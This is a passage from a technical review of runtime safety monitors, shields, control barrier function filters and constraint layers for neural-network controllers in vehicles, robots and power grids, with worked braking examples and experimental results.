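A monitor that replaces a network's unrecoverable proposals during training without penalizing them can leave the network dependent on the monitor. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on the fallback's replacement actions and penalized others for their own unrecoverable proposals. They then ran each network on its own from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained only on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, on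 average after about 15 of 500 steps, while the penalized networks never did.

### Black-box Simplex

A verified fallback can be hard to build. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need for one by checking a complete backup plan in every cycle. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes.) A second controller, which may also be a neural network, takes the first controller's command and adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command; otherwise, it continues with the plan it stored earlier.

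In the braking example, suppose the module has just carried out the first step of the plan "hold speed for one cycle, then brake to a stop" and still has the braking step stored. The controller now requests an acceleration. The new plan, "accelerate for one cycle, then brake to a stop", would end in a collision, so the module rejects it and the car brakes. The car would also brake if the second controller crashed or the simulation took too long.

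A stored plan must keep the system safe forever, including after its last command. A plan that ends with a car stopped meets this condition easily. For moving robots, Mehmood and colleagues require the plan to end with the robots on straight paths that never cross. They prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, if it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only permanently safe ones.

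A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers prove a second one, about transparency. The first controller keeps control at every step if all its commands are recoverable, if the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the module recognises every safe plan. Real planners and checks miss some safe plans, so some needless interventions remain.

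The main test used simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that start evenly spaced on a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The second controller consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The researchers compared Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, with the same networks used directly:

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
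|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

When the networks alone guided three aircraft, the aircraft came well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four aircraft, the networks kept them safely apart but made them take much larger detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex changed the direct routes only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required.

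With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was only half a foot above the limit. This margin was enough because the module used the same equations as the simulated aircraft. Real aircraft would deviate from the equations by far more than half a foot, so a designer would have to add an allowance for wind and modelling errors. Mehmood and colleagues show how to do this for seven robots by computing all the positions that each might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

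Simulating the aircraft was slower, at about 55 times real time for each one. If one laptop simulated all 15 in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second cycle. A real system would probably need faster code or several processors, or it would often have to fall back on stored plans.

### Synergistic Simplex

The monitors described so far rely on knowing where the obstacles are. In a self-driving car, this information usually comes from a neural network, which can miss an obstacle. An earlier design called Perception Simplex adds a simple detector that groups lidar measurements into objects by their geometry. The detector provably finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the network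 misses an obstacle that the simple detector finds, the car makes an emergency stop.

The simple detector has no lane information, so the car also stops for harmless objects beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these needless stops by letting the safety layer use the lane boundaries found by the neural network. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. The safety layer also alerts the planner to obstacles the network missed, so that the planner can propose a new route before the car brakes.

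The researchers tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs per design in each situation. They made the learned driver ignore a parked obstacle:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

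The lane information prevented most of the needless stops. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one. Bansal and colleagues tested the second link in another simulator, nuPlan, where the planner found a way past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links in one vehicle.

Safety layers normally exclude information from learned models, because an error in the model could otherwise disable the layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the layer uses such information from a function that is independent of obstacle detection. They rule out functions that feed into obstacle detection, such as shared preprocessing, because one fault there could cause errors in both the network and the safety layer.

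The theorem assumes that lane detection works. If it places an obstacle in the wrong lane, the car may fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and that Perception Simplex gives no guarantee in that case either. But their formulas show that the risk increases when both functions fail. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link, the probability of an unsafe outcome is 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer.

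It is unclear how often the detected lanes and obstacles would both be wrong at the same time. In the experiment, one neural network produced both from the same camera and lidar data, so an unusual scene could plausibly cause errors in both. All obstacles were stationary and all sensors worked, as the guarantee requires.

### Shields

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of actions. Suppose a pump that drains a tank must rest for at least three cycles after it stops. The tank holds 10 units, and the level rises by one unit per cycle while the pump is off. If a learned controller stops the pump at level 8, three more units flow in before the pump may start again, and the tank overflows. The controller may stop the pump at level 7, because the level will then rise only to 10.

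Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A shield is a component that enforces such a rule on a learned controller. An algorithm builds the shield from the rule and a model with a finite number of states. Here, each state combines the tank's level with the number of cycles since the pump stopped. The algorithm marks the states that break the rule, then keeps marking states in which no action is sure to avoid the marked ones, until there are none left to mark. The unmarked states form the recoverable set, and the shield blocks any action that could lead outside it.

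In a Simplex system, the safe fallback controller takes over completely, while a shield can leave the learned controller in charge and change only individual actions. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a shield for local violations and switching to the fallback controller for more serious problems.

Shields work well for logical rules but scale poorly. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states. Phan and colleagues note that a continuous system first needs a finite approximation. If the approximation leaves out something the real system can do, the shield may permit an unsafe action. A cautious approximation avoids this but makes the shield block more safe actions.

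### What "verified" adds

Even a braking rule that takes only a few lines of code and has been tested thoroughly might be wrong for a combination of speed, gap and cycle time that nobody tested. A proof covers all combinations, but only for a mathematical model of the car. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that turns such a proof into a runtime test of whether the real system still behaves like the model.

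Their example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. A controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds, where a negative flow drains the tank. The model and its safety claim fit into one formula of differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine software with continuous physics. The formula has the form

initial condition → [model] safety condition

The safety property is that if the initial condition holds, every run of the model leads to a state that satisfies the safety condition. For a tank that holds m litres, both conditions require the level x to be between 0 and m. The model repeats two steps any number of times. First, the controller picks any flow from −1 litre per second up to (m − x)/ε, where ε is the maximum time in seconds between decisions. Then the level changes at that rate for at most ε seconds, without falling below zero. The upper limit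 prevents an overflow because a flow of (m − x)/ε would fill the tank to exactly m after ε seconds. With a 100-litre tank at 99.8 litres and ε = 0.5 s, the controller may add at most 0.4 litres per second.

The model does not specify how the controller chooses the flow, so the proof covers any controller that respects the test, including a neural network. Engineers do the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every inference. ModelPlex then derives a monitor from the model. The monitor compares values before and after each step and accepts the step only if some run of the model could have produced it. ModelPlex derives the monitor inside the prover, so the derivation comes with its own proof. In an older version, external software simplified the monitors, and engineers had to verify the result again.

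For the braking car, with cycle time T, a monitor of this kind would accept an acceleration a only if

(v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d − vT − ½aT²

which is the comparison of 44.1 m with 41.75 m from the start of this section.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a ModelPlex monitor checks the controller's choices, as an ordinary Simplex monitor does, but also checks whether the plant's measured behaviour agrees with the model. If the tank's level rises faster than the model allows for the chosen flow, the proof no longer applies and a fail-safe action begins.

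This warning may come too late. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², while the monitor still assumes 5. The monitor lets the car hold its speed for a cycle, which leaves a gap of 42 m at 20 m/s. After half a second of braking, the car's speed is 18 m/s instead of the expected 17.5, so the monitor detects the mismatch. But the car now needs 40.5 m to stop and has only 32.5 m, so it will hit the lorry at 8 m/s.

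Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known bound, which the designer can build into the safety margin. With b = 4 in the formula, the monitor would not have let the car hold its speed, and the car would have stopped 2 m short of the lorry, but it would also brake earlier on dry roads. Without a known bound, the monitor can still detect a deviation at each measurement, but the fail-safe action is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

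Researchers have since closed some of the remaining gaps between the proofs and real systems. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors cannot fully measure their state. The proofs also assume exact numbers, but computers round them, so a rounding error could make a monitor accept an action it should refuse. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a tool that produces verified executable programs from verified models. VeriPhy uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single rounded values. A second prover, Isabelle/HOL, checks the part of the proof that covers this arithmetic.

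*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies these methods to a neural network that controls a car on a motorway. The monitor treats the network as a black box and needs only the values before and after each decision. Producing such monitors for larger systems is still a research goal. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed having language models draft monitors from written requirements and independent formal tools check each draft before use. This could save much of the specialist work, but the tools can only check a monitor against the stated requirement, so an error in the requirement would remain.

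Zheng and colleagues also note that some properties cannot become monitors, because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or take too long to evaluate. The car's braking rate, for example, is hidden because the car can measure it only by braking. Until then, the monitor has to assume a value.

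## Can an unsafe action be corrected instead of refused?

In the braking example, the monitor rejects an acceleration of 2 m/s² and brakes the car at 5 m/s², although the car could safely have accelerated at up to 0.93 m/s². A safety filter would instead reduce the acceleration to 0.93 m/s², because it changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system in the recoverable set.

### Control barrier functions

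Let h be a function of the state that is zero or positive inside the set where the system should stay, and negative outside it. (In the first section, h stood for the inequality constraints.) For the car, h is the spare distance d − v²/(2b), which starts at 12 m. A filter could wait until h reaches zero and then forbid any further decrease, but it would have to intervene abruptly. The barrier condition instead limits how fast h may fall everywhere in the set:

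dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. This means h may fall quickly when the state is far from the boundary, only slowly when it is near, and not at all when it is on the boundary. If α(h) = ch for some constant c, then h does not fall below its starting value times e^(−ct), so it never becomes negative. Engineers call h a control barrier function if every state in the set has at least one action that meets the condition and is within the actuator limits.

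Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built this condition into an optimisation problem that a controller can solve while it runs. It is easiest to solve when the dynamics are affine in the action, which means that the state s changes at a rate F(s) + G(s)a. Given a proposed action p, the filter then solves

minimise ‖a − p‖² subject to ∇h(s)·(F(s) + G(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

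where ∇h is the gradient of h. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in a, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard solvers handle quickly and reliably. If p already meets the constraint, the solution is p itself.

The car has only one action, so it needs no solver. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, which gives dh/dt = −v − va/b. With α(h) = ch, the barrier condition becomes

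a ≤ b(ch/v − 1)

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses the same h and braking limit, with c = 2 per second. In its example, a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s under a controller that never brakes. A switching filter brakes at 5 m/s² once the gap shrinks to 3.6 m. The barrier filter starts braking at 6.6 m and brakes more gently.

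With c = 2, the formula would let the car in the running example accelerate at 1 m/s². But it assumes that the filter can adjust the action continuously, while this car holds each action for half a second. Holding 1 m/s² for a full cycle would leave a spare distance of −0.15 m, so the car could no longer stop in time. A filter that acts in cycles needs a discrete version of the condition:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

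The designer chooses γ between 0 and 1, which sets the share of the spare distance that the car may use up in one cycle. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be recoverable, as the monitor does. Inserting the car's numbers gives

0.025a² + 2.125a − 2 ≤ 0

and the largest acceleration that satisfies this is 0.93 m/s². The filter therefore trims the request from 2 to 0.93 m/s². The car then has a gap of 41.9 m, exactly its stopping distance, and has to brake fully from the next cycle on. The table shows what happens if the learned controller keeps requesting 2 m/s².

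| Cycle | Switching monitor (m/s²) | Filter with γ = 1 (m/s²) | Filter with γ = 0.5 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | +0.93 | −1.93 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −3.35 |
| 3 | +2 | −5 | −4.08 |
| 4 | −5 | −5 | −4.47 |

After two cycles of braking, there is enough room for the monitor to accept the request, but one cycle later it has to brake again. This rapid switching, called chattering, is hard on machinery and passengers. The filter with γ = 0.5 brakes smoothly but intervenes when it does not strictly have to. It would override even a request to hold the current speed, which the monitor would accept.

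### Predictive safety filters

A barrier filter needs a suitable h before it can start. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a predictive safety filter, which instead searches in every cycle for a sequence of N actions that keeps the predicted states within all limits and ends in a terminal set. The terminal set is a small set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, this means standing still. The filter picks a sequence whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. It carries out only that first action and searches again in the next cycle, so the car need not stop.

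If the search fails in the next cycle, the rest of the previous plan is still valid but one step shorter. The filter repeats the search with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on until it finds a new full-length plan or reaches the terminal set. Black-Box Simplex also keeps its last valid plan, but it can only accept or reject plans from another controller, while the predictive filter finds its own plans and can adjust the first action.

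In the braking example, a predictive filter that plans ten cycles ahead also reduces the request to 0.93 m/s². With nine cycles it allows no acceleration, because only eight remain after the first cycle, which is enough to brake from 20 m/s but not from any higher speed. Planning fewer cycles ahead takes less computation but makes the filter more restrictive.

### Reachability and a comparison of the filters

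Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest recoverable set. For each state, it finds the largest safety margin that any control could maintain from then on, and the state is recoverable if that margin is at least zero. The filter passes the learned controller's actions through unchanged until the margin is close to zero, then applies the control that best preserves it.

The calculation usually covers the state space with a grid, so it scales as poorly as a shield does. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues used about 20,000 grid points for a pendulum with two variables, and the calculation took roughly a minute on a laptop.

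They used the pendulum to compare the three methods. It had to stay nearly upright while a controller pushed it with full torque, reversing direction every two seconds. All the filters kept it within its limits, but they differed in other ways:

| Filter | Needed beforehand | Computation in each cycle | Restriction on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A valid h and a model | A small quadratic program | Smooth, but with a smaller safe set than reachability |
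| Predictive | A model and a terminal set | A trajectory optimisation, several orders of magnitude more work | Smooth, with a large safe set at 20 steps and a small one at 2 |
| Reachability | A model and a margin for every state | Little, since the margins are already known | Large safe set, with some chattering |

The predictive filter is better suited to limits that change. If a new obstacle appears, the filter adds a constraint to its next search, while a barrier function or a table of margins may have to be recomputed.

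All three filters compute the best correction for the current moment, which may not be the best over time. Wabersich and colleagues also calculated the corrections an ideal filter would make if given every future request in advance. It overrode the controller for about the first two seconds and then stopped intervening, with far less total correction than any of the real filters. Future requests are rarely available to a real filter, but if the controller is a neural network, the filter can predict them by running the network on a model of the system.

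The "closest" safe action is also ambiguous when a controller has several good options. A learned driving controller might be equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If it proposes the left and the left is blocked, the closest safe action may be to stop. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) therefore compares the filtered plan with the controller's whole distribution of actions, so that passing on the right also counts as close.

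### Filters on a humanoid robot, a loader and a car

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested filters on a detailed simulation of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 actuated joints. The robot had to follow a walking command without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. In a harder version, a push threw it off balance at the start. A fall counted as safe if the robot fell away from the protected area.

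The researchers compared three designs. The first was a neural network trained only to walk and recover from pushes. The second added a barrier filter to the same network. This filter treated the robot as a disc that can change its velocity instantly, and corrected only the walking command. The third, FAITH, used a learned filter that corrected all 29 joint commands and was trained together with its walking network. Each design ran 4,096 times per task. "Return" is the total reward for walking well.

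| Task | Design | Runs without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking | Barrier, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Walking | Barrier, moderate setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Walking | FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Pushed | No filter | 21.53% | 123 |
| Pushed | Barrier, strictest setting | 84.52% | 116 |
| Pushed | Barrier, moderate setting | 78.56% | 117 |
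| Pushed | FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

The walking robot entered the protected area in 804 runs with the unfiltered network, 12 with the moderate barrier filter and 2 with FAITH. Both filters reduced the return by about 3%. The barrier filter, which is simple and uses a rough model, was therefore almost as good as FAITH, which controls every joint.

The pushed robot is a less convincing case for FAITH. FAITH's safety rate was less than one percentage point above that of the strictest barrier filter, a difference that could be chance, but it lost 35% of the return while the barrier lost 6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the robot giving up its balance to stay clear of the person. In their demonstrations on a real G1, which did not include safety statistics, the robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the protected boxes after a strong one.

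In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) put a predictive filter on a 23-tonne Caterpillar loader. The machine has only a GPS receiver, a steering-angle sensor and a motion sensor, so its computer gets no data on which gear is engaged. Their neural network could predict the loader's motion from past measurements, but it was too slow for a filter that has to plan ahead in every cycle.

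The solution was to divide the work between two learned controllers. One adjusts the engine and brakes 100 times a second to reach a requested speed. With this controller, a few simple equations describe well how the loader responds to speed and steering requests. The second controller makes these requests four times a second, and the filter uses the equations to check them. Every plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop before any obstacle, and a safety margin covers errors from uneven ground.

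Without the filter, the real loader strayed from its planned path by up to 0.87, 1.54 and 1.91 m on three routes. The second deviation occurred when the loader overshot the point on a slope where it should have changed direction. The third route began with a curve that the steering could not follow immediately. In simulation, the loader with the filter avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to its path than it did with existing filters, because this filter also penalises departures from the path. The complete system ran in real time on the real machine under production conditions. Roullier and colleagues report that it stayed precise and safe, which is encouraging, but a working site offers few chances to observe near-collisions.

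Because a filter needs only the proposed action, it can also correct a person's commands. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a driver tried to race a real car around an oval track while a learned filter checked the driver's commands. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 Nm before bends. The car stayed on the track, and each correction took about 3 milliseconds to compute.

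### Finding a valid barrier function

The spare distance works as a barrier function because it accounts for the brakes. The gap d alone would not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration, so a filter using h = d would have nothing to adjust. For a car on a straight road, the right formula follows from school physics. For larger systems, Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that finding a barrier function is NP-hard.

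Engineers therefore use functions that cover only part of the recoverable set. One common method, sum-of-squares programming, searches among polynomials of a fixed degree. Hess and colleagues point out that it typically needs polynomial dynamics, which excludes many real systems. Another method is to build the barrier for a simplified model, as in the humanoid experiment. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn a convex set already shown to be safe directly into a barrier function. This avoids the search for h, but engineers still have to find the set.

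The predictive filter avoids much of this difficulty because its terminal set can be small and simple. But for nonlinear systems, its optimisation may take too long or fail to find a plan even when one exists.

### When no action is safe enough

Sometimes no available action meets a barrier filter's condition. Suppose the vehicle in front of the car changes lanes and reveals the lorry only 35 m ahead. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, so h is −5 m. The barrier condition now requires h to rise, but even full braking only keeps it constant. If the filter includes the braking limit, its quadratic program has no solution.

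There may also be no solution when two barriers conflict, for example if another car is following too closely for hard braking to be safe. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute in advance a region where a solution always exists. There is no comparably general method for nonlinear systems.

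A designer must therefore decide what the filter does when the optimisation has no solution. The car should still brake, since it would then hit the lorry at 7 m/s instead of 20 m/s. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, let the predictive filter exceed its limits at a penalty, so that the optimisation always has a solution. They prove that this version leads the system back towards the states where the original filter works. This helps after a small disturbance but not after a collision.

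FAITH handles both situations with the same network. During training, the filter is penalized slightly for changing an action and much more for predicted harm, so it should choose the least harmful action when none is safe. In the pushed runs where every design entered the protected area, FAITH entered by 15 cm on average, compared with 25 cm without a filter and about 17 cm with the barrier filters.

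### Errors in the model and the measurements

A filter that corrects actions as little as possible often leaves the system at the edge of the recoverable set, where small model errors matter most. After the filter reduces the acceleration to 0.93 m/s², the car has no spare distance, so brakes slightly weaker than the model assumes would cause a collision.

A robust barrier function requires the condition to hold for the worst disturbance within a stated range. To cover the wet road from the previous section, the filter must use a braking rate of 4 m/s² in its calculation. The spare distance at the start is then only 2 m, and with γ = 1 the filter replaces the requested acceleration with braking at about 3.2 m/s².

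Predictive filters handle model error by tightening the limits inside the plan, with larger margins for steps further ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this keeps the system safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and the first search succeeds. They tested it on a controller learning to swing a simulated pendulum upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. With their settings, the margin grew to 38% of the limit by the end of the 20-step plan. The controller learned the task in eight attempts without a violation, while the same learning method broke the limits without the filter. The filter also made fewer corrections as the model improved.

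Most filters also assume a known state. With a camera, the distance to the lorry must be estimated, and an error in that estimate causes an error in h. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) calls filtering from camera images an open challenge.

### Learned barrier functions

If h is too hard to derive, a neural network can learn it from simulated successes and failures. This makes filters possible for systems such as the humanoid, but a learned filter has the same weakness as the controller it supervises. Zhang and colleagues describe FAITH's learned safety function as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

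Their tests on a simple system show that safety can depend on the size of the penalty for harm used in training. A point mass had to stay between two walls while its reward encouraged it to go beyond them, and the exact recoverable set was known. FAITH kept the point mass safe in every run that started inside this set, with almost the same return as the optimal controller. Halving the maximum penalty still gave 99.99% safety, but when the researchers cut it to a quarter of its original value, nearly every run ended in a violation. The exact set isn't known for a humanoid, so results there can't be checked against it.

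*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared a valid filter with a learned approximation in simulated navigation tasks. The valid filter simulated the backup manoeuvre before accepting an action and allowed no violations. The learned approximation relied on a network's estimate instead and allowed some violations, though far fewer than the methods without a filter.

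An error margin measured on data can fail as well. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a learned model with a fixed margin for its errors. The margin covered between 0.3% and 95% of the actual errors, depending on which trained controller was running. Each controller took the system to different states, and the model was much less accurate in some of them. The study also corrected an earlier result on a pole-balancing task from zero violations to violations in about 14% of steps.

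On a simulated quadrotor, the filter in that study prevented all violations of the limits it included, but the aircraft broke other limits in 12.6% of steps.

A learned filter therefore needs verification of its own. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this easier by training a filter structured as a quadratic program instead of a general neural network. Hess and colleagues warn that proving that a set is safe can take as much effort as validating the controller, depending on the size of the system and the uncertainty in its model. In that case, a filter is worthwhile mainly if engineers can keep using it while they retrain or replace the controller.

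### Controllers that come to rely on the filter

A controller trained without a filter has not learned to account for how the filter will change its actions. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated driving task where the reward was highest close to a boundary. The controller earned an average return of 19.2 with no violations when it trained through the filter, compared with a return of 9.0 and violations in 1.6% of runs when its training did not include the corrections.

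*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that if the filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, the best controller trained through the filter performs as well as the best safe controller. The proof does not cover learned filters, which let some unsafe actions through and change some safe ones.

The drawback is that nothing in training teaches such a controller to avoid proposing unsafe actions. In FAITH, the reward contains no safety term, and the filter corrects dangerous actions before they have consequences. The controller could become as dependent on its filter as some of Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks were on their monitor.

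Penalising the controller for each correction, as Phan and colleagues did for unrecoverable proposals, should reduce this dependence on the filter, but it also brings back the conflict between safety and performance that Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep out of the reward. A designer who is certain that the filter will always run can accept the dependence, but if the filter might fail or be switched off, it is probably worth losing some performance to get a controller that is mostly safe on its own.

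The training method also has to record the right action. Some methods learn a value for each action the system carries out, then adjust the controller towards actions with high values. If the filter replaces the action the controller proposed, the system never carries out the original, so its value remains a guess. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the controller optimises against these guesses whenever the filter acts. FAITH instead credits the outcome to the proposed action, so the controller learns what its proposals lead to after filtering.

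## Can a network be built so that its outputs satisfy the constraints?

A safety filter sits outside the learned model and corrects its actions while the system runs. Designers can also build the correction into the network as a constraint layer, a final stage that maps the raw output to a feasible or nearly feasible one. Unlike a penalty in the training loss, the layer still acts after training. Designers can train the network and the layer together so the network adapts to the correction.

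The simplest layer clips each output to a range. In the three-bus grid with a load of 150 MW, the rating of line 1-3 limits generator 1 to 120 MW. Clipping the prediction (123, 27) therefore gives (120, 27). Line 1-3 now carries 89 MW, which is within its rating, but 3 MW of load goes unserved.

A projection instead picks the feasible output closest to the raw one. The feasible dispatches form the segment from (50, 100) to (120, 30), and the point on it closest to (123, 27) is (120, 30). Generator 2's output rises by as much as generator 1's falls, because the projection enforces the balance and the line rating together. Here the result is also the cheapest dispatch, but the closest feasible output is often not the best one.

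### Linear constraints

Some layers enforce only part of the constraints. In *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow*, Khanal (2025) predicts DC dispatches for a 30-bus grid and corrects them in a loop. Each pass measures the gap between generation and load, shares it among the generators in proportion to the widths of their ranges, and clips the results. The loop stops when the gap is below 0.005 MW, or after 15 passes.

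Khanal reports 100% feasibility, but the loop ignores line ratings, so it would return (123, 27) unchanged. It can also run out of passes before it closes the gap. If a generator with 90% of the combined range is already at its limit, each pass closes only a tenth of the gap, and a fifth remains after the last pass.

*HardNet* (2024) presents a layer that enforces several linear constraints with a single formula, even if they depend on the input. Let J be a matrix with one row per constraint, containing the rate at which the constrained quantity changes with each output, and let r be the vector of residuals. For a raw output y, the layer returns

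y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r

For the power balance and the rating of line 1-3, J has the rows (1, 1) and (2/3, 1/3). The prediction (123, 27) has residuals 0 and 1, and the formula gives (120, 30).

This formula keeps every satisfied constraint at its current value, so fixing one constraint cannot break another. But the result may not be the closest feasible output. The dispatch (110, 43) produces 3 MW too much and puts 87.7 MW on line 1-3. The formula changes it to (113, 37), which leaves the line flow at 87.7 MW, while the closest feasible dispatch is (108.5, 41.5).

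After one step, all the linear constraints hold, up to rounding. But the formula requires the rows of J to be independent, so there can't be more constraints than outputs. Adding the two generators' ranges to the example would give four constraints for two outputs. *HardNet* also proves that the layer does not restrict what the network can learn, as long as the target function satisfies the constraints.

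### Moving out from an interior point

Another kind of layer starts from a point inside the feasible set and moves towards the raw output until it reaches a limit. In the three-bus grid, the dispatch (85, L − 85) is a suitable starting point for every load L between 85 and 185 MW. At a load of 150 MW, it is (85, 65).

The layer can find the limit by bisection. It first tests generator 1 at 104 MW, the midpoint between 85 and 123 MW, with generator 2 supplying the rest. This is feasible, so the search continues between 104 and 123 MW. If a midpoint is infeasible, the search continues in the lower half. After ten tests, the remaining interval is less than 0.04 MW wide, and the layer returns its lower end, which has passed the test.

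The difficulty is finding an interior point for every input without running a solver each time. Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, do this for local distribution grids with solar panels, where the AC equations make the feasible set non-convex, often with holes. Before the system goes into use, they construct a convex set inside the feasible one and compute a linear rule that turns the loads and the available solar power into a point in that convex set, for every input within a stated range. While the system runs, finding the interior point takes only a matrix multiplication.

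The objective was to minimise line losses and unused solar power. Zhu and colleagues applied three methods to the same test cases, with loads and solar power up to 25% above or below normal:

| Grid | Method | Feasible outputs | Gap to the optimum | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | Network with penalties | 87.2% | 1.71% | None |
| 33 buses | The same, projected by IPOPT | 100% | 1.89% | 89 ms |
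| 33 buses | The same, with bisection | 100% | 1.95% | 3.2 ms |
| 129 buses | Network with penalties | 69.4% | 3.19% | None |
| 129 buses | The same, projected by IPOPT | 100% | 3.37% | 159 ms |
| 129 buses | The same, with bisection | 100% | 3.72% | 7.1 ms |

Bisection was more than 20 times as fast as the projection, and its solutions were only slightly further from the optimum. Most of the gap to the optimum existed before either correction. A network trained without penalties came within 0.08% and 0.43% of the optimum on the two grids, but only 48% and 9% of its outputs were feasible.

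Zhu and colleagues' guarantee holds for grids that operate without loops, as most local grids do, and for inputs within the stated range. Outside that range, the point assumed to be interior may be infeasible, so the layer should test that point too.

### Convex constraints

When the feasible set is convex, a layer can compute the projection by splitting the constraints into two simpler groups, as *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin et al., 2025) does. In the three-bus grid, this method would add the flow on line 1-3 as a third variable. The first group would then contain the power balance and the equation that defines the flow, and the second would contain only the ranges of the three variables. Projecting onto the first group takes one matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the second only requires clipping each variable to its range.

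Πnet alternates between the two projections using the Douglas-Rachford algorithm, which sets each new starting point from the difference between their results. The iterations converge to the closest feasible output, provided that some point strictly satisfies the inequalities. The layer outputs the result of the first projection, so the equalities hold even if the algorithm stops early, but the inequalities hold exactly only in the limit.

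On artificial problems with 1,000 variables, 1,000 linear constraints and a non-convex objective, Πnet took 6.3 milliseconds for one problem, while IPOPT took 10 seconds. For a batch of 1,024 problems, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and IPOPT took about three hours. Grontas and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the output's largest constraint violation was at most 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of the solver's. Πnet comfortably met this standard, which is lower than IPOPT's.

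Convexity is a serious restriction, since the AC power flow equations don't satisfy it, though the DC equations do. Grontas and colleagues also used Πnet to plan paths for fleets of vehicles with limits on speed, acceleration and position. They left out collision avoidance because the set of paths that keep two vehicles apart is not convex.

### Completing equalities and correcting inequalities

DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, was an influential early method for more general constraints. Its network predicts some of the outputs, and a layer computes the rest from the equality constraints. DC3 then reduces violations of the inequality constraints by taking small steps that preserve the equalities.

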